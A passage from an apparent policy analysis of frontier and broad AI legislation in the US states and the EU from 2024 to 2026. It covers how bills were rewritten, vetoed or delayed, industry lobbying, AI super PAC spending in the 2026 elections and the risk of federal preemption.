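New York's bill followed a similar course, except that the governor rewrote it instead of vetoing it. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

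New York governors sometimes sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes in the next session, a custom known as the chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul used it in December 2025. The agreed changes removed the ban on deployment, reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's, but the sponsors kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Hochul said the result built on California's law to set a common standard for leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. The legislature passed the changes in March 2026.

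Governor JB Pritzker, another Democrat, signed Illinois's SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026. It kept the independent audits that California and New York had dropped. California already required the largest developers to publish frameworks, so Illinois could add an audit to work those companies had already begun. The clause that lets developers follow an equivalent federal regime may also have made the audit easier to accept, because companies could hope that Congress would replace it before 2028.

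The later two statutes build on California's, so the three are not independent successes. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, Hochul would have had no enacted model to offer in place of the ban on deployment, and she might have signed a stronger law or none.

### The ledger

The table lists the twelve bills in their final form, or the last form they reached.

| Bill | Kind | Outcome | Frontier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
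| EU AI Act | Broad | Law, 2024 | Yes, added during passage |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Broad | Law, 2025 | Yes, in one article |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Broad | Law, 2024, signed with reservations | None |
| Connecticut, SB 2 of 2024 | Broad | Passed the Senate; no House vote | None |
| Connecticut, SB 2 of 2025 | Broad | Passed the Senate; no House vote | None |
| Virginia, HB 2094 | Broad | Vetoed, 2025 | None |
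| Texas, HB 1709, replaced by HB 149 | Broad | Law, 2025, after the sponsor removed most duties | None |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Broad | Law, 2026 | Whistleblower rules and internal reporting |
| California, SB 1047 | Frontier-only | Vetoed, 2024 | Reasonable care, shutdown, audits |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier-only | Law, 2025 | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower rules |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier-only | Law, 2025, after an agreed rewrite | Published framework, incident reports |
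| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier-only | Law, 2026 | As in California, with yearly audits |

Five of the eight broad bills became law, as did three of the four frontier-only bills. Only three of the broad bills put any duties on frontier developers into law, and two of those were in the EU and South Korea. The contrast is sharper among the American states, where one of six broad bills produced frontier rules, and very limited ones, compared with three of four frontier-only bills.

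Among the American bills, the weight of a bill's duties predicted whether it became law better than its scope did. SB 1047 was narrow and demanding, and Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act was also narrow and demanding until Hochul had it rewritten. Broad bills with heavy duties failed in Connecticut and Virginia, and the one in Texas became law only in a much lighter form. SB 53 and Connecticut's SB 5 differ greatly in scope, but both imposed light duties, and both passed. Colorado's Act is the main exception, though its governor asked for changes the day he signed it.

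This makes the American record a poor test of the effect of scope alone. No state legislature has passed a broad bill with duties on catastrophic risk as strong as California's, so nobody knows what a governor would do with one. The four broad bills that failed or were cut back before Connecticut's succeeded all ran into trouble over hiring, lending and ordinary business, and none had serious frontier duties. They are evidence that broad bills are hard to pass, but much weaker evidence about whether frontier duties make passage harder or would survive the bargaining.

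Party control also complicates the comparison. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when the frontier-only statutes passed, and also in Colorado and Connecticut. Virginia's government was divided. Texas, the only Republican-run state in the table, passed a broad law with no frontier duties, so it is unclear whether a Republican legislature would accept a frontier-only statute. The EU and South Korea, unlike these states, have no governor who could block a bill alone, and that may explain their results just as well as the breadth of their laws does.

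The table also overstates the success rates of both kinds of bill, because it mostly contains bills that became prominent. CT Mirror counted eight states attempting comprehensive AI laws in 2025, and the table omits most of those attempts, along with frontier bills that made little progress, such as Michigan's House Bill 4668. Adding the missing bills would lower both success rates by an unknown amount. Enactment is also a generous measure of success, since the table counts Colorado's Act even though its duties never took effect.

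## Which companies and groups opposed the bills

More than 150 lobbyists worked on Colorado's AI Act in August 2025, when the governor asked a special session of the legislature to reconsider it, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Five national technology associations were the main organised opponents of Illinois's frontier-only bill in spring 2026. The Colorado figure probably includes lobbyists for the Act's supporters, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a broad law gives many more organisations a reason to hire lobbyists.

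### Who fought the broad bills

Colorado's legislators made concessions to several industries before they passed the Act in 2024. Insurers counted as compliant if they followed the state's existing rules on insurance algorithms, and banks did if their supervisors examined them under equivalent guidance. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could skip much of the paperwork if they did not train the software on their own data. Despite these exemptions, EPIC, a privacy group that wanted to keep the Act's protections, said in 2025 that the Act had faced intense lobbying for repeal or delay since it passed.

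Even the lighter 2026 replacement has drawn complaints. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general in October 2026 to revisit his draft rules on automated decisions and chatbots. The groups said the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply.

Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, followed Senator Maroney's bills from early on. Its *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024) noted that his first bill contained "many, but not all" of the points a state working group had agreed on. *Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2* (Thierer, 2025) opposed the next year's version on behalf of R Street, a free-market think tank. The Connecticut Hospital Association reprinted a newspaper article on the opposition, *Proposed CT artificial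 intelligence law moves forward* (Keating, 2025), in its daily news clips, so hospitals were at least watching the bill.

After its governor's 2025 veto, Virginia took a much more cautious course, with a 2026 law that orders a study of independent AI auditing.

Companies that a bill would not regulate may oppose it too. Colorado's House Bill 1212 of 2025 would have protected foundation model developers' employees who reported risks to public safety. According to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill*, the cable company Comcast registered several lobbyists against it. The Colorado Competitive Council, a business group linked to Denver's chamber of commerce, also opposed it. Amazon, which develops such models, registered only to monitor the bill. The state's ACLU and a teachers' union supported it.

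### How the frontier developers changed position

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, gathered signatures from start-ups for a letter opposing it. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI.

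Anthropic neither fully supported nor fully opposed the bill. It asked for changes, and after the August amendments its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the company had had "mixed feelings" because precise tests could be too rigid and soon go out of date.

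Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Two industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against the bill at the time, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and had asked Newsom to accept a federal safety agreement or the EU's Code of Practice in place of California's own requirements. The request was reasonable, since OpenAI had just signed the Code. It also shows that a developer could use a broad European law to argue against a separate California statute.

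New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement after months of negotiations, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes as heavily influenced by industry. When Governor Hochul signed the agreed version in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and asked for a federal law.

In Illinois in 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill to exempt frontier developers from liability for AI disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it and, according to Fortune (2026), called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Both companies supported the state's other frontier bill, SB 315, which became law. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes an OpenAI representative telling senators that Illinois, California and New York could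 lead with "aligned frameworks", though OpenAI still preferred a federal law.

| Text | OpenAI | Anthropic | Investors and associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Mixed; leaned toward the amended bill | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Asked to substitute federal or EU rules | Endorsed | CTA and Chamber of Progress opposed |
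| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the final text | Welcomed the final text | Industry lobbying helped remove the audit |
| Illinois, SB 3444 (2026) | Supported | Opposed | – |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported | Five associations objected to the audit |

Google and Meta have been less visible since 2024. NYU Stern names only Anthropic and OpenAI as breaking with the technology lobby over SB 315. Google and Meta have long belonged to two of the associations that asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill, although such groups do not represent every member's position on every bill.

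### The argument over the Illinois audit

The five associations, which included Chamber of Progress, concentrated on one provision of SB 315, the yearly independent audit. In its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice asked the governor to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit, arguing that no standards or certified auditors existed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association made the same point three days later in its *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026). CTA had urged the Senate sponsor to wait for results from California and New York, and TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected in committee.

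Their point has some merit, since the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first. NYU Stern replies that the audits do not begin until 2028, and that an auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework doesn't need an agreed definition of a safe model. That second argument holds when the framework is specific, but not for the vague promises NYU Stern finds in some published frameworks, such as a statement that the company "may" consult outside experts.

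NetChoice also warned that start-ups and smaller companies would suffer most. This objection was one of the most effective against broad bills such as Virginia's, but it hardly applies to this one, because the audit requirement covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Despite NetChoice's opposition, the House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

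CCIA, a technology association, offered Virginia's study as a better model, along with Connecticut's 2026 Act, which it said took a similar approach. The Connecticut Act is a broad law, but CCIA presented it as a lighter alternative to a frontier-only statute.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. Its main donors are Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million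 each.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics, describes it as funded chiefly by Anthropic. However, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the gift could free up the nonprofit's other money for elections. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

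AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Citation Needed's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). About $50.2 million of it helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The money came from both supporters and opponents of regulation. By June, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million, more than the $22 million spent by "pro-innovation" groups, according to figures Fortune (2026) took from the publication Transformer.

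The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, about a third of the total Citation Needed had recorded for the network by July. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the two networks' total on Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures. Bores told NOTUS that such spending was like a venture capital investment for the donors, because their returns could be in the trillions.

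Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary in June, despite a large advantage in outside money. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored.

Four races show that the returns were mixed. The figures come from Stan and from Citation Needed's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

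| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in the Democratic primary | Rutinel won |
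| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |

Both networks mostly backed likely winners, so their win rates overstate their effectiveness. A news article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted during the campaign reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and that Public First had won ten of 11 races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

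Some of the money went to state races, which matter more for the laws compared here. Meta set up its own political committees for state races in 2025. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) lists California, Illinois and Texas among the eight states that received most of the industry's state-level political funding, much of it for candidates friendly to the industry.

### Testing the two predictions

Businesses covered by Colorado's broad law organised without the difficulty that Olson's theory implied, because banks, insurers and technology firms already had associations and lobbyists. Companies also organised in Europe, where Airbus signed a 2025 letter asking the EU to pause parts of its AI Act. A better prediction was that a broad bill would draw objections from businesses in legislators' own areas. Governors Lamont and Youngkin both justified their opposition with worries about local jobs or small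 firms, which nobody could plausibly raise on behalf of a handful of frontier developers.

The prediction that a few rich companies would fight hard against frontier-only bills describes SB 1047 well. By 2026 it fits investors better than developers, since Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to defeat the sponsor of a frontier statute that two leading developers had already welcomed. By contrast, Rutinel was a House sponsor of Colorado's broad 2024 Act, and Citation Needed's account of his race lists AI money supporting him and none opposing him. The comparison covers only two candidates, and an open seat in Manhattan attracts money for other reasons, but the difference is what Wilson's account of concentrated costs would lead us to expect.

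Wilson's categories do not include a regulated company that helps fund supporters of regulation. Because Anthropic supported SB 315, Illinois legislators could vote for it without facing a united industry. With OpenAI also in support, the remaining opponents were mostly associations objecting to one section. Legislators would find such political cover harder to get for a broad bill, because an endorsement from two banks would not reassure hospitals or landlords.

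The campaign against Bores may also have been meant to warn other legislators. Pritzker still signed SB 315 thirteen days after the primary, but the legislature had already passed it. The 2027 sessions will better show whether state legislators have become more reluctant to sponsor such bills.

### Did the companies accept only what they already did?

Frontier developers may have stopped opposing these bills because legislators had removed everything they minded, and much of the record supports this explanation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required reasonable care, and later accepted laws that mainly require documents. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its own safety policy and the system cards it already published, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. If this explanation is right, legislators learn little from an endorsement except that the bill is easy to obey, and counting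 frontier-only statutes as successes exaggerates what they achieved.

Illinois is a partial exception. Its bill included a new legal duty, a yearly compliance audit by an outsider, and both companies supported the bill while their industry's associations called the audit impossible. But Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could pass its audit and still release something risky.

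Self-interest could also explain a company's support for rules that cost it money. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business, and a company with a large safety staff can meet reporting duties more cheaply than a rival without one. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is harder to explain that way, because the bill would have protected it from the same catastrophic claims as OpenAI.

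## What happened when broad laws were reopened

Companies that lose the fight over a bill can ask the legislature to reopen the law afterwards, and a broad law's frontier duties could then weaken along with the rest. Two broad laws went through a major revision in 2026. The EU's AI Act contains frontier duties, so its revision tests this danger directly. Colorado's 2024 Act had none, so its replacement shows only how much of a broad law can disappear and which parts go first. (South Korea has amended its Act too, without touching the frontier article.)

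### The request for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a month before the EU's duties on general-purpose models were due to apply, the heads of European companies published an open letter asking for a delay. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reports 46 signatories, including executives of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the chip equipment maker ASML and the model developer Mistral. They addressed the letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and three of her colleagues, with the subject line "Stop the Clock", according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*.

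The executives wanted a two-year pause for both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. In the passage that Pinsent Masons quotes, their complaint about the model duties was that the Code of Practice had still not appeared. That was fair, since the Code was two months late. But an airline and a car maker, which do not train frontier models, were asking the EU to suspend the rules for companies that do. Putting frontier duties in a broad law creates this danger, which arose here before those duties had begun to apply.

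Within a week, on 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations responded by writing to the Commission against both a pause and any reopening of the Act, as EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) records. The Commission published the Code the next day, which removed the executives' stated reason for including the models in the delay they sought. It also refused a general grace period, though Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported the refusal with the qualifier "at this stage". The duties on models began on 2 August 2025 as planned.

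The high-risk rules were a year from taking effect, and their technical standards were far from ready. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology policy, had already said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the rules if standards and guidelines were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

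The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start after it decided that the conditions were right. The German AI Association (2026) otherwise welcomed the proposal but objected that companies could not plan around such a trigger. The Parliament and the Council replaced the trigger with fixed dates.

The Council and Parliament moved fast by EU standards. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament's two lead committees approved theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9. The full Parliament backed that position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Their talks stalled in late April over products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery (Mondaq, 2026), and ended in a deal in May. According to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the Parliament adopted the regulation on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, and it came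 into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
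| Ban on certain sexual deepfakes | No such rule | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The legislators said they chose the longer delays because standards and national authorities were both late, which would have made compliance more expensive than they had expected.

The 16-month delay will be permanent for some products, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the original dates, a company that first sells a CV sorter in October 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. Now it can keep selling new copies of the same design for years without meeting them. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

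Legislators permanently lightened several other duties. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. Firms just above the size limit for small and medium-sized businesses get some of the relief that smaller ones already had. Machinery is removed from the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product safety law gives equal protection, so that the corresponding AI Act requirements can stop applying.

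The Omnibus also postpones until December 2027 the requirements for AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as software that protects a power grid. This part of the delay is relevant to catastrophic risk. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency, but software whose failure would endanger people still counts.

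The reopening also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has no reasonable safeguards. The second condition can apply to a general-purpose image generator, so the simplification gave some frontier developers a new duty. The Act is now more explicit about safeguards against fake nudes than about safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen, which it covers only through the general duty to mitigate systemic risk.

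### More work for the AI Office

The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems built on general-purpose models, where the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model. If Google sold hiring software built on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise similar software built on Gemini by an unrelated company. The Office also takes over supervision of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in critical infrastructure, regulated products and courts, as well as some uses by police and banks.

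For these systems the Office can inspect premises, order access, accept binding commitments and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The Office's powers over the models themselves come from other articles, which the Omnibus did not amend.

Whether this helps with catastrophic risk depends on staffing. An office that already knows a company's model is well placed to supervise the chatbot built on it. But national authorities can now ask the Office to look into a suspected breach, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. A steady flow of such requests could take up the time of the staff who should be reading safety reports on frontier models. Legislators seem to have seen this problem, because they added a paragraph requiring "adequate resources" for the Office. That paragraph doesn't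 change the EU's budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

### Why the frontier chapter survived

The Omnibus changed only one paragraph of the chapter on general-purpose models, the one on assessing and approving codes of practice. It left the duties, the dates and the threshold of 10^25 operations unchanged, although several people had asked for more changes.

- The July 2025 letter would have delayed the model duties until August 2027.
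- CCIA, the technology association that later fought the Illinois audit, complained in November 2025 that the proposal failed to raise an "outdated" compute threshold, according to Euronews (2025).
- An unsigned lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, asked during the final talks for a pause of the entire Act until at least August 2028, explicitly including the rules on models.
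- The same paper backed a clause from the Parliament's draft that would have told national regulators to weigh the effect of enforcement on competitiveness and innovation. It wanted the clause to bind the AI Office too.

None of these requests succeeded, and the competitiveness clause disappeared. A small change in the other direction also failed. The committees' text would have required companies to document incidents involving the most capable models in a "consistent manner", according to PPC Land (2026), but the final regulation leaves the incident duty unchanged.

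Timing probably did the most to protect the chapter. When the Commission made its proposal, it could describe the model duties as "already applicable". Suspending a rule in force is harder to defend than postponing one that has not started, especially after companies have spent money on complying. Postponement disappoints the people the rule would have protected, but it leaves nobody worse off than the day before.

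The justification for delaying the high-risk rules did not apply to general-purpose models either. High-risk systems lacked standards and, in some countries, a regulator, while general-purpose models had a finished Code of Practice and were overseen by the AI Office. If the Code had been a year late, as the standards were, there would have been much the same case for delaying the duties on models.

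The companies directly affected also applied little pressure, since most of the leading developers had signed the Code. Mistral had asked for the pause in July 2025 and then signed the Code. Other industries cared more about articles outside the frontier chapter. The Federation of German Industries concentrated on product certification and testing, and machinery was among the subjects that held up the final talks. Before the March vote in the Parliament, ERTICO, a transport technology network, highlighted amendments on high-risk rules and relief for small firms.

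Legislators had their own reasons to leave the chapter on models alone. It was a 2023 compromise that France, Germany and Italy had nearly blocked, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. Legislators also needed a deal before August 2026, and reopening the dispute over models would have put at risk the quick delay that many governments and companies badly wanted.

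This moderately favours broad laws. The revision did not weaken the frontier duties along with other parts of the Act, and the many other disputes may even have drawn attention away from those duties. But the conditions were favourable, and legislators considered requests to weaken the frontier chapter partly because they had already reopened the Act over late standards for hiring tools and medical devices. Those delays would not have been a reason to reopen a separate EU statute on frontier models.

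Frontier-only statutes can be revised too. New York's governor negotiated away the RAISE Act's ban on deploying dangerous models before the act took effect, without needing complaints from banks or hospitals. CCIA could still get a higher EU threshold without another omnibus, because the Commission can raise it by delegated act. Kaplan's figures on Claude's training make that request harder to justify.

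### Cosmetic change or deregulation?

Critics have attacked the Omnibus from opposite directions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks that the Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has only gained time. Agustín Reyna, director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC, described the November 2025 proposal as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

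Raposo is mostly right that the changes to the text are cosmetic. A high-risk system that has to comply in 2028 will face nearly the same requirements as one that would have had to comply in 2026. But the exemption for products first sold during the delay and the removal of machinery from the main regime are more than cosmetic. The Commission expects the package to save companies up to €5 billion by 2029, which the German AI Association took as evidence of how large the burden had been.

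Reyna's charge fits the delay better than it fits the final regulation as a whole. The delay gives more time to everyone who sells or uses high-risk AI, including large technology companies but also banks, employers and medical device makers, many of them European. The regulation also gave the largest platforms a single, more powerful supervisor and subjected makers of image generators to a new ban, neither of which matches BEUC's description. The consumer group's complaint is strongest on the rights of job applicants, who will wait 16 months longer for protection from badly designed CV-sorting software.

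Support for the package shrank between the Parliament's two votes. In June the final text passed by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, up from 23 in March, according to the European Parliament. Votes in favour fell by 146 while votes against rose by only 12, so most of the doubters were unwilling to stop the delay.

Neither criticism has much to do with catastrophic risk. The chapter that covers it was nearly the same after the Omnibus as before.

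### Colorado's delay and suspension

Timing did not protect Colorado's Act as it had the EU's model duties, because none of the Act's duties ever took effect. Governor Polis asked for changes on the day he signed it in May 2024. In the special session of August 2025, the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. The bill was SB 25B-004, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs an AI compliance company.

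That extra time went into designing a replacement. A state working group on AI policy proposed a narrower framework, which Mondaq compares with the 2024 Act. Under both the proposal and the final law, companies must keep records for at least three years, and lenders can combine the state notice with the one that federal credit law already requires. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the replacement to a bipartisan committee's report and mounting concern about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own Act. The EU agreement can have been at most a late influence, since it came in May 2026, the month Colorado's legislature finished its work.

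On 27 April 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the old Act while the case continued (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, also said that he would not enforce the old Act over the summer while the state prepared for its replacement (Lowenstein Sandler 2026).

The House passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 9 May by 57 votes to 6 (PPC Land, 2026). It had passed the original by 41 to 22. Polis signed the new law on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old one was due to take effect. Manny Rutinel, a House sponsor of the 2024 Act, also sponsored the replacement.

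### What Colorado dropped and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and replaces the 2024 text. According to Davis Polk (2026), the new law omits the duty of reasonable care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and detailed disclosures to consumers. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, schooling, health care or public benefits.

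| Matter | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons | Plain-language account of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
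| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Right to sue under the law | None | None |

Under the 2024 Act, a Denver employer that used software to score job applicants would have had to assess it for discrimination first and keep managing that risk. Under the new law, the employer must tell an applicant in advance that it uses such software and, if she is refused because of a low score, explain the refusal within 30 days. It must also let her correct her data and, if commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person with authority to reverse the decision. The applicant keeps most of her rights, but the employer no longer has to check the software for discrimination before using it.

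PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. That fairly describes what the applicant keeps, but it understates the loss of prevention. Prevention is what matters for catastrophic risk, where a notice within 30 days would be worthless. If legislators reopening a broad law tend to keep remedies and cut duties that apply before harm occurs, frontier duties would be among the first cut, because nearly all of them apply before harm occurs. Colorado is a single case, and the EU did not follow this pattern with its model chapter. But the EU's chapter was in force and had a working Code, while Colorado's preventive duties were not in force and had no such code.

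Particular industries also benefited. The earlier Act already had accommodations for insurers and banks. The replacement deems insurers compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to the state's own insurance rules on algorithms, and it exempts medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees. Hospitals and other bodies under federal health privacy law are exempt from most of it, except when they make employment decisions. They must still tell patients that they use such technology. Holland & Knight (2026) describes these protections as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 Act. Wilson's theory predicts this kind of client politics for amendments.

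The law comes closest to addressing frontier models in an exclusion. A chatbot that answers questions or generates content falls outside the definition if nobody markets or intends it for decisions about people and its terms of use forbid that use. A frontier developer that meets the first condition can therefore stay outside the law by adding a sentence to its usage policy. The exclusion makes sense in a law about hiring and lending, but it shows how little such a law offers against misuse.

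Colorado's legislature, like the EU's, added narrow rules on a conspicuous harm while cutting general ones. In the same month, it passed a separate chatbot law that requires operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and prepare for users who mention suicide. Legislators in both places seem to have found it easier to defend specific protections for children and victims of abuse than broad duties on business.

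The replacement Act gives the Department of Law only $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it will need 0.4 of a full-time post. With that money, the attorney general must write the rules and act as sole enforcer of a law that applies to employers, landlords, lenders and schools across the state. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

### The rules due in January 2027

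The attorney general must adopt two sets of rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. One covers what companies must disclose after an adverse decision, and the other consumers' rights to correction and review. He may also write rules on the rest of the law (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). His office filed draft rules on 11 August, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) and industry comments on the revised draft.

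Who has a right to an explanation depends largely on how the rules interpret "materially influence". Suppose software ranks 300 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. A broad interpretation would give the other 280 applicants, whose applications nobody read, the right to an explanation. A narrow one might treat the ranking as an aid to the recruiter's choice. The draft includes a presumption on this point, which the US Chamber of Commerce wants cut back to the wording of the statute. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups submitted joint comments asking for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing.

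Businesses have also asked for more time. Weiser's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replies that this promise does not bind later decisions. He has a point, particularly because the final rules are likely to appear only shortly before they apply. He asks that the rules take effect no sooner than twelve months after publication, or that the office write its leniency into the rules.

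*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that the start date was still 1 January as of 20 November, although xAI's lawsuit could still change it. If the Chamber got its full twelve months, the duties in the rules would start around the end of 2027, more than three and a half years after Colorado first passed a law on the subject.

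## Federal bills that would override or copy state laws

A state law can also lose its force without the state's own legislature acting. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. The frontier duties of the EU and South Korea do not face this risk, because no higher legislature could displace them. The American frontier statutes do, and they are fairly easy to preempt because Congress can describe their subject in a few lines and has its own reasons to regulate the same handful of companies.

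### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The clause covered rules on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, so it would have blocked both Colorado's 2024 Act and any frontier statute. It included no federal duties to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Republicans were promoting similar language again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not enact it.

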